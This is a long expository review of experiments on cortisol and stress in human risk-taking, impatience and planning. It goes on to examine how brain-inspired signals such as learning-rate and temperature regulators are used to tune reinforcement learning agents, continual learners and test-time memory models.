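The two best-known experiments on cortisol and financial risk found opposite effects, with one finding that cortisol made people more cautious and the other that it made them less so. Cortisol is the other obvious candidate for a signal that sets the risk level, as the drug studies gave little reason to connect serotonin with caution. It rises under stress, and people often become careful when they feel threatened.

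### From the hypothalamus to the adrenal glands

Cortisol comes from outside the brain, but the brain controls its release. Under stress, the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, releases a hormone that prompts the pituitary gland to send a second hormone into the blood. The second hormone makes the adrenal glands, above the kidneys, produce cortisol. When cortisol reaches the brain, it suppresses both hormones, and this negative feedback eventually limits the rise in cortisol.

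Cortisol peaks about 20 to 40 minutes after stress begins, according to Pabst, Brand and Wolf (2013), whereas a burst from the locus coeruleus reaches the frontal cortex in less than a tenth of a second.

The brain has two kinds of cortisol receptor, which Sarmiento, Ríos-Flórez and colleagues (2024), in *Do stress hormones influence choice?*, describe in a review of drug experiments. Mineralocorticoid receptors bind cortisol about ten times more readily than glucocorticoid receptors do. They are therefore largely full even at rest, while the glucocorticoid receptors fill mainly at the daily peak and under stress. In the simplest model of binding,

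share of receptors filled = C / (C + K)

where C is the concentration of cortisol and K is the concentration that fills half the receptors. Let K be 1 for the first kind and 10 for the second. If cortisol rises from 2 to 20, the first kind goes from 67% full to 95%, and the second from 17% to 67%. One broadcast signal can thus have separate effects in its low and high ranges.

Both kinds of receptor have slow effects as well as fast ones that begin within minutes. The slow effects work by switching genes on and off, so they take an hour or more to appear and can last for many hours. The fast and slow effects may also push behaviour in opposite directions. *The effect of hydrocortisone administration on intertemporal choice* (Riis-Vestergaard, van Ast and colleagues, 2018) summarises evidence that the fast effects act together with norepinephrine to favour reflex-like responses, while the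 slow ones shut down norepinephrine's effects and improve working memory. If cortisol stays high for days or weeks, it can also change the connections between neurons.

Cortisol levels vary widely even without stress. In *Testosterone, Cortisol and Financial Risk-Taking*, Herbert (2018) notes that the adrenal glands release cortisol in pulses about 90 minutes apart, and that levels are four to five times higher in the morning than in the evening. A regulator triggered by a fixed cortisol level might therefore activate every morning. Herbert also describes a mechanism closer to a real threshold. Most cortisol in the blood is bound to a carrier protein and can't enter the brain. Once the carrier is full, any further cortisol can enter, so a modest rise in the blood can produce a surge in the brain. This threshold affects how much cortisol reaches the brain, but it doesn't establish how cortisol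 affects risk-taking.

### Eight days of raised cortisol

An earlier study of traders in the City of London found that their average cortisol rose by 68% over eight days as markets became more volatile. Kandasamy, Hardy and colleagues (2014), in *Cortisol shifts financial risk preferences*, set out to reproduce that rise in volunteers and measure its effect on their choices. They recruited 20 men and 16 women. Of these, 28 took hydrocortisone, the medicinal form of cortisol, for one eight-day period and a placebo for another, in random order. The other eight took a placebo both times, to check for practice effects. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who was taking what.

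The volunteers took their capsules three times a day, which kept cortisol from falling in the evening as it normally does. The first dose raised the cortisol in their saliva to 235% above placebo, and over the following days it averaged 69% above, almost exactly the increase seen in the traders. On the first and last days they took a dose, waited 90 minutes and then chose between 45 pairs of lotteries, one of which could pay out real money.

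The first dose had no significant effect on their choices. By the end of the period, they had become much more cautious. For example, in one pair of lotteries, they became more likely to choose the one worth £64 on average over the one worth £71, whose payouts had nine times the variance.

The size of the change is easiest to see with a formula. Suppose that an amount of money x has a subjective value, or utility, of

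u(x) = xʳ

If r is 1, twice the money is worth twice as much, and the person cares only about the average payout. If r is below 1, each extra pound is worth less than the one before, so the person will give up some of the average to avoid risk. On placebo, r was 0.50, and after eight days of hydrocortisone it was 0.35. A coin toss for £100 or nothing has a utility of half of 100ʳ, which equals the utility of a certain payment of

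£100 × 0.5^(1/r)

This comes to £25 when r is 0.50 and £14 when r is 0.35, so the volunteers would in effect have accepted £11 less to avoid the coin toss.

This result counts against a simple threshold. Cortisol rose 235% on the first day and an average of 69% over the rest of the period, so the first rise would also have crossed any threshold that the second one crossed. The volunteers had taken a dose 90 minutes before each test, but only the second test came after a week of raised cortisol, which suggests that the duration of the rise mattered more than its height.

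The evidence is limited because only 28 people took the hormone, although the main comparison was significant (p = 0.022). Kandasamy and colleagues also found that, relative to women, men on hydrocortisone gave more weight to small probabilities and less to large ones. This makes long shots more attractive, so even in this study the hormone did not increase every kind of caution.

### A single large dose

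Cueva, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Cortisol and testosterone increase financial risk taking and may destabilize markets*, report two experiments that suggest the opposite. In the first, 142 men and women traded an asset in groups of about ten. Everyone knew the asset was worth £1, so paying much more made sense only if someone else would pay even more. Men with higher cortisol beforehand made more trades, while women with higher cortisol showed a weak tendency to make fewer. In groups that included men, average cortisol before trading explained about a third of the variation in how far prices strayed from £1. The researchers measured cortisol in this experiment but did not alter it, so the results cannot show that cortisol caused these differences.

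In the second experiment, young men took a capsule containing either 100 milligrams of hydrocortisone or a placebo, waited an hour and then divided their money between two simulated stocks over 80 rounds. A week later, they repeated the task with the other capsule. The analysis included 29 men. On hydrocortisone, they invested 70% more in a stock when its price was highly variable (p = 0.030), but their investment in less variable stocks and their total investment did not change significantly. They also didn't expect larger price rises, so Cueva and colleagues concluded that cortisol had made them more willing to take risks.

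The size of the change depended heavily on which capsule the men took first. Men who took placebo first invested 177% more in the risky stocks after switching to hydrocortisone. Men who took hydrocortisone first invested only 13% less after switching to placebo. Practice could explain the gap. If the drug multiplied risky investment by about 1.8 and a week's practice multiplied it by about 1.55, the two effects together would raise investment by roughly 177% in the placebo-first group. In the other group, practice would offset much of the drop from stopping the drug, leaving investment roughly 13% lower.

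A more serious problem is that the variable stocks also had higher average returns. A man who invested more in them may have been less afraid of losses or more attracted by gains. The lotteries in Kandasamy's study allow a cleaner measurement because their odds and prizes are stated.

Both teams think cortisol could destabilise financial markets, but for opposite reasons. If Kandasamy and colleagues are right, long periods of volatility make traders take less risk just when the market needs buyers. Cueva and colleagues' results instead suggest that a sudden shock makes traders take more risk, and their trades then move prices even more. Both effects could occur in the same traders at different times.

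### Dose, timing, sex and task

Cueva and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because a brief rise in cortisol encourages risk-taking and a long one discourages it. This is plausible, but Kandasamy's first dose should then have increased risk-taking, and it had no significant effect. For a wider comparison, the table adds five other experiments, four from the review by Sarmiento and colleagues and a newer one by Fricke, Alexander and colleagues (2025), reported in *Risky decision-making in the balloon analogue risk task*. Participant counts include people who took a placebo and, in some studies, people who took other drugs.

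| Hydrocortisone | Time before the test | Participants | Task | Risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 45 minutes | 104 men | gambles | lower when only gains were possible |
| 20 mg | 45 minutes | 92 men | gambles | no change |
| 20 mg (Fricke and colleagues) | 45 minutes | 94 men and women | balloons | no change |
| 20 mg | 85 minutes | 103 men and women | balloons | higher, in men only |
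| 40 mg | 2 hours | 29 men | gambles | higher |
| 100 mg (Cueva and colleagues) | 1 hour | 29 men | stocks | higher |
| first dose (Kandasamy and colleagues) | 90 minutes | 36 men and women | lotteries | no change |
| eight days (Kandasamy and colleagues) | 90 minutes after the latest dose | 36 men and women | lotteries | lower |

In the balloon task, each click inflates a balloon and adds a cent to its value, but if the balloon bursts, the player loses the money. Fricke and colleagues used the same version of the task as an earlier experiment in which 20 milligrams of the drug had made men take more risks, but they did not replicate that effect. However, their volunteers waited only 45 minutes between taking the drug and playing, and they had already played once before taking it.

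Sarmiento and colleagues conclude that timing probably matters, because risk-taking increased only in experiments with a wait of about an hour or more. But the experiments with longer waits mostly used larger doses too, so the effects of timing and dose are hard to separate. A long wait also isn't enough on its own. Kandasamy's volunteers didn't take more risks 90 minutes after their first dose, and neither did 11 men in another experiment an hour after taking 50 milligrams of cortisone, which the liver converts to cortisol.

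Sex does not explain the conflicting results, because the strongest evidence for greater boldness comes from men, and men also made up most of Kandasamy's volunteers. Dose may partly explain them. Cueva's 100 milligrams was ten times the dose that Riis-Vestergaard and colleagues chose to imitate moderate stress.

The broadest comparison, *Unpacking the link between hormonal fluctuations and risk-taking* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025), combined 66 results on cortisol from 3,933 people. The average effect on risk-taking was −0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.09. This makes a strong general effect in either direction very unlikely. However, the analysis covers natural differences in cortisol as well as administered doses, so an average near zero could hide opposite effects at different doses or durations.

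Experiments that stress people directly have produced equally mixed results. Fricke and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which stress slightly increased risk-taking. Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues tested 120 people on two days and found no effect (*Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*, 2016). *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time‐dependent manner* (2016) reports that people became less risk-averse soon after a stressful experience but not later, whereas volunteers in *Making decisions immediately post-stress* (2025) chose the risky option less often. Sarmiento and colleagues point to studies that used the same stressful interview and the same balloon task but found that risk-taking increased, decreased or did not change. Stress also releases norepinephrine and other chemicals, so even a consistent result would not show what cortisol does.

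Kandasamy's volunteers became more cautious after eight days of high cortisol, but most single-dose studies found either no change or more risk-taking, so the evidence doesn't support a general rule that high cortisol makes people cautious.

### Impatience and planning

Cortisol may also affect other settings, such as how much people discount delayed rewards. Riis-Vestergaard and colleagues had 78 men choose between €20 at a later date and a smaller amount sooner. One group took 10 milligrams of hydrocortisone 15 minutes before choosing, to test its fast effects. A second group took it 195 minutes before, to test its slow effects, and a third took only placebos. On placebo, €20 in a year was worth about €12.80 tomorrow. For the men who had just taken the drug, it was worth about €10.30. In a model fitted to all the choices, their annual discount rate was 64%, compared with 31% on placebo.

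The men who had waited 195 minutes did not differ significantly from those on placebo. The effect may wear off, but the experiment does not establish that timing matters, because the two hydrocortisone groups did not differ significantly from each other either (p = 0.16). The researchers had expected the slow effects to make people more patient, but found no sign of this.

Risk and impatience are also hard to tell apart in these choices. Suppose a year's delay reduces the utility of any reward to 64% of what it was. With r at 1, €20 in a year is worth €12.80 tomorrow. With r at 0.8, it is worth €11.45. The person looks more impatient, although only the utility curve has changed. Riis-Vestergaard and colleagues found that their result held under a small change in the curve but not under one this large. They think a change in the curve is an unlikely explanation, because the first dose in Kandasamy's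 study did not produce one.

Stress as a whole has no clear effect on impatience. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, pooled 11 studies and found an average effect of −0.18 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.57 to 0.20.

Some evidence suggests that stress changes how people plan. A model-based learner uses knowledge of how the world works to predict where each action will lead, while a model-free learner repeats whatever was rewarded before. In the usual test, a first choice leads to one of two places, where the person makes a second choice and may win money. Each first option usually leads to its own place but occasionally to the other. Suppose someone picks A, ends up in the place that B usually leads to, and wins. A model-free learner picks A again because a win followed it, while a model-based learner picks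 B because B is more likely to lead back to that place.

Otto, Raio and colleagues (2013), in *Working-memory capacity protects model-based learning from stress*, tested 56 people on this task. Half first held a hand in icy water, and the other half used water at room temperature (Science News, *When stressed, the brain goes ‘cheap’*). People with a stronger stress response relied less on model-based choice, especially if they had a small working memory, but model-free choice did not change. *Stress enhances model-free reinforcement learning only after negative outcome* (2017), a later study of 52 people, found that stress strengthened model-free learning, but only after bad outcomes. In both studies, stress shifted the balance towards simpler methods, which may suit an animal that has no time to think.

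The effects on learning may also differ between individuals. Luksys, Gerstner and Sandi (2009), in *Stress, genotype and norepinephrine in the prediction of mouse behavior using reinforcement learning*, trained mice to find food by poking their noses into a hole. A simple learning model could predict what the mice did if its settings varied with stress, recent performance and genetic strain. Stress changed the balance between exploring and exploiting, but its effect depended on the strain. In people, stress tends to make learning worse. A master's thesis that pooled 30 studies found a small to medium impairment (Steiner, 2025).

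### What makes cortisol rise?

A regulator also needs something to measure. Herbert describes cortisol as responding to threatening, unpredictable events that a person has no evident way to cope with. *Novelty, Stress, and Biological Roots in Human Market Behavior* cites evidence that cortisol rises most in tasks that people can't control and on which others may judge them badly. The rise in traders' cortisol during volatile markets also fits Herbert's description.

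de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, tried to find out which kind of uncertainty is stressful. On each of 320 trials, 45 people saw one of two rocks and guessed whether there was a snake under it. Every snake came with a painful electric shock. The odds for each rock changed every 26 to 38 trials, so people had to keep learning. The researchers fitted a learning model to each person's guesses to estimate three things: how random the person thought the outcome was, how unsure they were of the odds, and how quickly they thought the odds were changing.

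Randomness, which corresponds to expected uncertainty, was the best predictor of how stressed people said they felt. If p is the probability of a shock, this uncertainty is

p(1 − p)

Uncertainty is 0.25 when the probability of a shock is 50%, and 0.09 when it is 90%. For the same number of recent shocks, people therefore felt more stress when they had no idea whether a shock was coming than when they were almost sure of one. Their pupil size and sweating followed the same pattern. People whose stress followed uncertainty more closely also made better guesses, although this correlation does not show that stress helped them.

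Cortisol rose about 20 minutes after the first shocks, which confirmed that the task was stressful, but it changed too slowly for de Berker and colleagues to compare it with uncertainty from one trial to the next. The study therefore shows only that the feeling of stress and the body's fast responses follow uncertainty. The idea that cortisol accumulates uncertainty over a longer period remains a guess.

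An artificial agent that predicts the probability p of a bad outcome can compute p(1 − p), but this would be a poor danger signal on its own because it falls to zero when disaster is certain. The agent also needs to measure how likely harm is and how much control it has over the threat. One measure of control is how much the predicted probability of harm varies across the available actions. If that probability is 80% whatever the agent does, the agent has no control over the threat.

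### What a slow signal offers

The most useful feature of cortisol for a designer may be its slowness. Let s be a measure of threat above the normal level for the situation, updated every minute. A regulator can accumulate it with the rule

h ← h + 0.001 × (s − h)

The accumulated signal, h, stays low during brief alarms and rises if the threat persists. The increases in Kandasamy's study provide example values for s. If s is 2.35 for 90 minutes, h reaches only 0.20. If s is 0.69 for a week, h passes 0.5 in less than a day and settles at 0.69. A regulator that acts when h passes 0.5 therefore ignores the brief, strong alarm and responds to the weaker, lasting one. No threshold on s could do this. The numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has shown that the brain adds up cortisol in this way.

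The drawback is that the agent recovers slowly. After the threat ends, h takes more than five hours to fall from 0.69 to 0.5, and the agent keeps its altered setting throughout. The accumulator is also too slow to stop a sudden danger, so an agent needs a separate, faster response for that. In animals, long-lasting stress can damage the system that is supposed to end it, but an engineer can at least cap h.

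The signal could adjust the exponent r in the utility formula. If the agent can predict the range of outcomes for each action, changing r changes its choices without further learning. Neither the biology nor the name "cortisol" shows whether a rise in h should lower or raise r, although a language model told that its cortisol is high may act out the popular idea of stress.

Whether a rising h should make an agent more or less cautious depends on its situation. Suppose an animal needs 5 units of food to survive the night and can choose between a certain 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10. Taking the 4 means death, so under this kind of lasting threat the animal should gamble. But if a software agent can stop and ask a person for help, stopping does little harm, and a mistake could do lasting damage, a rising h should make it more cautious.

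## Can brain-inspired signals tune an agent that is still learning?

Regulators modelled on neuromodulators have helped learning agents in several small experiments. It is less clear that imitating the brain caused the improvement, because engineers can adjust the same settings in other ways and few of the experiments compare the brain-inspired regulators with those alternatives.

### A bandit that keeps changing

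The clearest early test is Lee and colleagues' Doya-DaYu agent, named after Doya, Dayan and Yu. It sets its learning rate to ℰ/(ℰ + 𝒜) and its temperature to the average ℰ, where ℰ is disagreement within an ensemble and 𝒜 is noise in the rewards.

The agent repeatedly chooses among five options with random payoffs, a task known as a five-armed bandit. Each option's payoffs have a mean between −5 and 5 and a standard deviation between 0.001 and 2. After every 500 choices, there is a 40% chance that all five options change, so one set of payoffs lasts 1,250 choices on average. The agent isn't told when they change.

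Lee and colleagues compared the agent with two other methods: Boltzmann choice, which is the softmax rule with a fixed learning rate and temperature, and Discounted-UCB, which adds a bonus to options it has rarely tried recently. They searched for the best settings for both methods but did not tune their own agent. The best softmax had a learning rate of 0.25 and a temperature of 4, at which an agent picks an option worth 4 over one worth 0 only 73% of the time. The temperature has to be high enough for the agent to find the new best option after a change, but because it is fixed, the agent keeps picking worse options for the rest of the period. The best discount for Discounted-UCB was the largest value in the search, so a wider search might have improved its results.

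The measure of performance was regret, the difference between the reward the best option would have given and the reward the agent received. Over 210 runs, Doya-DaYu had higher regret than the other agents just after a change and lower regret later on. Its total regret was lower, and the gap grew with the number of changes. Its learning rate and temperature rose after each change and then declined, as intended.

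Lee and colleagues also tested one version that received the true noise of each option and another that received the true values of both uncertainties. Agents did better the more true values they received, and by the end of each period the fully informed version chose the best option significantly more often than the two rivals. The agent's estimates of uncertainty are therefore a bigger weakness than the formulas that use them.

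Measurement is hard because both noise and a change in payoffs produce errors. The ordinary agent estimates noise by averaging its squared errors, so it can count part of a change as noise. Suppose an option has a noise variance of 1 and its average payoff drops from 3 to −3. The first error is about −6, and if the agent moves its noise estimate a tenth of the way towards the squared error of 36, the estimate rises from 1 to 4.5. This lowers the agent's learning rate just when it should rise. Disagreement within an ensemble can also miss the change. If every member predicts 3 and learns from the same payoff, their predictions fall together and still agree, so the members need to learn from different outcomes.

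The fully informed agent avoids both problems because its ℰ is the actual squared error of its estimate, here 36. That gives a learning rate of 0.97, which corrects the estimate almost at once. Lee and colleagues expect better methods to narrow the gap, but some of it will remain because no real agent can know exactly how wrong it is.

The two regulators can also interfere with each other. In a simpler simulation with two options, Lee and colleagues raised the temperature by a fixed amount around each payoff reversal. The extra exploration sped up learning when they held the learning rate constant. When the formula controlled the learning rate, the extra exploration did not always help, because it reduced uncertainty sooner and so lowered the learning rate. They also outlined a version of the agent for larger problems, but their experiments cover only bandits.

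### Tuning without biology

In 2020, Wang wrote that learned settings were already popular in machine learning because they improved performance and saved people from tuning by hand. Three methods from around that time adjust the same settings that neuromodulators control in Doya's theory.

Soft Actor-Critic, a 2018 algorithm used mainly for controlling robots, has a version that adjusts its own temperature. The designer chooses a target for the entropy of the agent's choices, which measures how random they are. In simplified form, the rule is

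τ ← τ + c × (target entropy − current entropy)

where c is a small constant. The rule works like a thermostat, and it handles one problem better than Lee's formula does. Suppose two options differ in value by 0.5 and the target corresponds to picking the better one 73% of the time, which requires a temperature of 0.5. If all rewards become ten times larger, the rule raises the temperature to 5 and the agent still picks the better option 73% of the time. Lee's temperature would rise a hundredfold. But the thermostat does not detect that the rules have changed. It acts only when choices become more or less random than the target.

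Meta-gradient methods instead calculate how a slightly different setting would have changed the result of the last update. In the lever example, a first reward of 1 moves the slow learner's estimate from 0.5 to 0.55. If the next reward is also 1, a higher learning rate would have given a better prediction, so the method raises the rate. If the next reward is 0, the method lowers it. Learning therefore speeds up when successive errors are in the same direction, as they typically are after a change, and slows down when errors alternate. In 2018, researchers at DeepMind used this approach to tune the discount factor. Lee and colleagues object that such methods add settings of their own, often rely on strong assumptions about training, and can produce very noisy updates.

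DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) chose its settings by trial and error. Before each episode of play, a bandit algorithm picked one of 32 combinations of discount factor and exploration strength, favouring those that had recently earned high scores. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used Atari benchmark. This method needed no theory of what uncertainty means, but the agent had to play whole episodes to find out whether a setting was good.

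These methods are now part of the field's history, and much current training uses simpler tools. In *Position Paper*, Li, Milling and colleagues (2026) point to learning rates that fall along a preset cosine curve and AdamW, an optimiser related to Adam. They call neuromodulation an underexplored alternative.

Feedback still has a place in training language models to reason. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025) describes a method that makes many attempts from each intermediate point in a solution to estimate that point's value, V. It then multiplies the learning signal by

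exp(V before − V now)

If the value rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the factor is 0.82, which keeps the model from settling too early on one approach. If it falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the factor is 1.22, and the model learns more from what follows. The rule makes the model learn faster after a setback, as a "stress" signal might, but it doesn't refer to the brain.

### A stress signal for the learning rate

Tiwari (2025), in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, gives an agent three signals called stress, curiosity and confidence. Stress, which Tiwari compares to tonic norepinephrine, accumulates bad surprises and raises the learning rate:

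σ ← 0.95σ + 0.05 × max(−δ, 0)

learning rate = 0.0003 × (1 + 5 tanh σ)

The tanh function levels off at 1, so the learning rate can rise to at most six times its base value.

Tiwari also tested the design, but the paper reports results for only two of its three tasks, with five random seeds. In the main test, an agent balanced a pole on a moving cart. After 500 episodes, gravity tripled and the pole became twice as heavy. EILS recovered in about 45 episodes and had a success rate of 76.5%. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, never recovered and succeeded 18.6% of the time. The paper also lists a recovery time of more than 800 episodes for PPO with a novelty bonus, which is hard to reconcile with 1,000-episode runs that had only 500 episodes left after the change.

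The comparison with PPO was lopsided. A fixed schedule had cut PPO's learning rate to 0.00001 by the time gravity changed, whereas stress raised the EILS rate to 0.0018, 180 times higher. EILS without the stress signal also failed, so its base rate of 0.0003 was probably too low. But the paper doesn't include the most important comparison, which is with an agent that has a constant rate of 0.0018. Stress stayed high after the change, settling at about 4, where tanh is almost exactly 1, so EILS in effect had a high fixed learning rate from then on.

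The formula also raises the learning rate in response to noise, not just change. Suppose an option gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability and the agent correctly values it at 5. Half of its errors are −5, so stress averages 2.5 and the learning rate is nearly six times its base value, even though the agent has nothing left to learn. The uncertainty formula would lower the rate here. Tiwari acknowledges that the agent may overreact in noisy environments. One remedy is to subtract the usual size of errors first, as Grossman's model of serotonin does.

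In the second task, an agent had to find a goal in a maze, and reaching it was the only reward. EILS succeeded 88.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for PPO with the novelty bonus and 12.4% for plain PPO. Tiwari credits the curiosity signal. However, the signal's formula makes choices more random when the agent can predict its surroundings well, while the discussion of the results describes the opposite.

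### A controller that learns its own signals

Designers can train the regulator instead of writing formulas by hand. Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues (2026) did this in *NeuMoSync* for continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another. Over a long series of tasks, networks often lose plasticity and learn each new task less well.

NeuMoSync keeps two sets of weights: the current ones, θ, and a slow average of past ones, φ. A small controller looks at the current input and a summary of every neuron's recent activity. It then computes four numbers for each neuron. Two of them, a and b, determine the weights that the neuron uses:

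w = aθ + bφ

The other two change how the neuron responds to negative input and shift its output. Ordinary training adjusts the controller and the network together, so nobody has to decide what the signals should represent.

The researchers tested it on image classification, with no actions or rewards. In the table, "random labels" means the network has to memorise arbitrary answers that change with every task. MAML and ANML are meta-learning methods, which train in advance on many similar tasks. The figures are average accuracy in per cent.

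| Task | NeuMoSync | Best conventional method | MAML | ANML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels (CIFAR-10) | 64.7 | 38.2 | 21.6 | 14.3 |
| Random labels (MNIST) | 58.7 | 36.4 | 20.2 | 12.3 |
| Shuffled class labels (CIFAR-10) | 92.8 | 90.1 | 92.4 | 30.4 |
| Scrambled pixels (MNIST) | 74.4 | 69.4 | 60.4 | 47.2 |
| New classes (CIFAR-100) | 78.7 | 72.5 | 75.3 | 80.1 |
| New classes (Tiny ImageNet) | 86.4 | 84.3 | 88.0 | 88.2 |

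NeuMoSync's gains are largest for random labels, where earlier answers don't help. Razavi Rohani and colleagues conclude that the network had learned how to memorise. When they started each method from random weights, at least one rival learned faster than NeuMoSync on each benchmark, so its advantage came from experience with earlier tasks.

At each switch to a new task, the controller sharply reduced the size of a, which weakened the influence of the current weights. This was unexpected, because reducing a also slows learning, whereas the norepinephrine signal in Yu and Dayan's theory would speed it up. With plain gradient descent, halving a makes the change in θ half as large, and that change then counts half as much in w, so w moves only a quarter as far. The drop in a looks more like the network-reset account, or like Tervo's rats, which relied less on what they had learned when norepinephrine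 was high.

The signals only loosely resemble a neuromodulator, though, because each neuron gets its own signals, which vary with each image. The most important design choice was having the controller apply one shared rule to all neurons. Two controllers with a shared rule, built on different architectures, reached 64.7% and 63.3% on the first task in the table, while a controller without one reached 47.5%.

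### How fast is it worth learning?

Njaradi, Latham and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance*, derive a learning rate from costs and benefits. Their agent has performance P(t) at time t and pays a cost of βμ² for learning at rate μ. It wants the highest total of performance minus cost over an episode that ends at time T. On the best schedule, P(t) + βμ(t)² stays constant. At the very end there is no time left to benefit from learning, so μ is zero and the constant must equal the final performance, P(T). This gives

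μ(t) = √((P(T) − P(t)) / β)

If β is 1 and the agent's expected final performance is 0.9, the learning rate should be 0.63 when performance is 0.5 and 0.14 when it is 0.88. The agent should learn quickly at first and more slowly as it improves.

In a small simulated task, the formula matched the best schedule the researchers could find numerically. On handwritten digits, where training was noisier, it earned a higher total than the best fixed rate. The agent has to forecast its own final performance, but the formula still beat the best fixed rate when the forecast was off by up to 20%. Njaradi and colleagues suggest that an agent could base the forecast on memories of similar tasks.

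The formula could also respond to change. If performance fell from 0.88 to 0.5, the learning rate would rise about four and a half times. But the derivation assumes that the task stays the same. If 0.9 were no longer achievable, an agent that still forecast 0.9 would keep its learning rate high with no benefit. On a stable task, the formula works much like the common engineering practice of starting with a high learning rate and lowering it over time. Its advantage is that it lowers the rate as the agent improves, instead of on a fixed schedule.

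### Memory that learns at runtime

Some language models keep learning after training ends by updating a small memory as they read, while their main weights stay fixed. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) describes several such designs, including RWKV-7, which has "in-context learning rates". For these models, the learning rate is again a runtime setting.

The best-known example is *Titans* (2025), from researchers at Google. For each token, or word fragment, the model computes a key k and a value v. Its memory, M, is a small network that should return v when given k, and the loss ℓ is the squared difference between what it returns and v. The memory changes with every token:

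S ← ηS − θ∇ℓ

M ← (1 − f)M + S

The gradient ∇ℓ, which the paper calls surprise, is large when the memory's answer is far off. In these equations, θ is the learning rate, η determines how much of the earlier surprise carries over, and f is the fraction of the memory that fades. Carry-over helps the model store the words just after a surprising passage, even if they are not surprising themselves.

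If the memory is a single number, this is the lever example again. If M is 0.5, v is 1 and θ is 0.1, the gradient is −1 and M moves to 0.6, as it would with an ordinary learning rate of 0.2. Writing in proportion to surprise is therefore just error-driven learning, which a model with a constant θ would also do. Titans resembles neuromodulation because it computes new values of θ, η and f for every token, using layers that learned to do so in training.

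With 760 million parameters, the best versions averaged 52.5% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 48.6% for a standard transformer. In one test that required finding a detail in a 16,000-token text, a version that combined the memory with attention scored 95.2%, while three earlier memory designs scored 0%. Removing the fading reduced accuracy on long texts from 92.7% to 85.6%, and removing the carry-over reduced it to 87.1%. The paper does not test a constant θ, so it remains unknown whether varying the learning rate helps.

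Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt the model from its description because Google had not released the code. The memory helped in their tests. For example, it raised a ranking score for film recommendations from 0.34 to 0.43, although an established method scored 0.45. They also froze the rest of the model and let only the memory learn from new text, but after 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and then it slowly declined. They suggest the frozen layers kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory.

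Surprise can also be a poor guide to what is worth storing. *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (Swamynathan, 2026) retracts an earlier claim that storing the most surprising tokens separately improved recall. An indexing error had let the model copy the answer from its own input. In the corrected tests, the model never recalled a full eight-digit number in 2,250 trials. It stored at most 1% of the number's digits when the number appeared a tenth of the way into the text, but about half or more when it appeared in the middle of longer texts. At the start of a text, the memory has learned nothing, so everything is surprising and the number does not stand out. Recall still failed when Swamynathan forced the model to store the number, so storage was not the only problem. The experiments used one very small model and a single training run.

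Typically, no skill carries over once these memories are cleared, so *ATLAS* (2025), a follow-up to Titans, uses the term "test time memorization." A memory that keeps changing can also overwrite what it learned earlier in the same text. To prevent this, *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (2026) puts new items in a separate store, where later updates cannot alter them.

### Did the neuroscience add anything?

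A schedule fixed in advance cannot respond to an unforeseen change, as PPO's failure on the cart shows. Feedback can solve this problem, but it does not have to be inspired by biology. Lee's learning-rate formula has the same form as the Kalman filter, and engineers already use statistical tests to detect sudden changes in bandit tasks. Doya-DaYu beat fixed settings and one standard exploration rule in the bandit experiment, but the experiment did not include such a test or a meta-gradient method, so it does not show that Doya-DaYu's signals are better than other kinds of feedback.

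A learned optimiser is a network that learns from many tasks how to update another network. A hand-written formula needs no such training, so it can be used in an environment unlike any the designer has seen. Lee's agent did well without any tuning. When similar tasks are available for practice, learning the signals may work better. After training in advance, ANML, which is also inspired by neuromodulation, beat NeuMoSync on both new-class tasks, though it did far worse on the others.

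So far, neuroscience has mainly contributed ideas about what to measure, the most useful of which is to distinguish noise from change. Copying the brain more closely would make the design harder to test. In *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks*, Mei, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2025) argue that several neuromodulators usually contribute to each task and that designers should combine them, but even Lee's two regulators interfered with each other.

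A fair test would give a brain-inspired regulator, a meta-gradient method, a simple change detector and a well-chosen constant learning rate the same amount of tuning. It would also include periods when rewards become noisier but their averages stay the same. A regulator that distinguishes noise from change should slow learning in those periods, whereas the EILS formula would speed it up.

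## Can they change the behaviour of a trained agent whose weights are fixed?

They can, but only through settings that enter the calculation of the agent's actions. A number that appears only in the training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise, does nothing once the weights are fixed. The proof takes two lines. Let k be such a number and w* the weights that training arrives at:

in training: w* = the weights w that minimise loss(w, k)

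in use: probability of action a = π(a | s; w*)

The second line does not contain k, so changing k after training leaves every probability exactly as it was.

Some settings that look similar do have an effect. A temperature applied when the agent chooses an action belongs to the second line. If a recurrent policy receives its latest reward as an input, doubling that reward at runtime can also change what it does next.

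### Settings in the loss

Dario Fumarola and Jin Tan Ruan of Amazon Web Services got this wrong in the first version of a project on neuromodulation and made it the central point of the second. The first version, *Mood Swings*, has three settings. A dopamine gain multiplies the prediction error, and a serotonin risk coefficient subtracts a penalty for being near danger:

δ = k_dopamine × (r − k_risk × danger + γV(s′) − V(s))

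A second serotonin coefficient adds a training bonus for keeping the agent's choices varied. The main test was a maze game like Pac-Man, in which the danger is 1/(1 + d) when the nearest threatening ghost is d cells away.

Raising the dopamine gain from 1 to 4 increased the average score from 134 to 155 and the share of episodes ending in a collision from 2.1% to 4.2%. Turning on both serotonin coefficients instead lowered the score to 124 and the collision rate to 0.7%. *Mood Swings* presents rewriting these three numbers as a way to switch behaviour online.

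*Mood Manifolds*, Fumarola and Ruan's full paper on this version, describes a different procedure. They trained a new network from scratch for each of 36 combinations of settings with each of five random seeds, 180 networks in all, so changing the combination meant replacing the network. The results show that the settings affect what an agent learns, but they are not evidence of runtime control.

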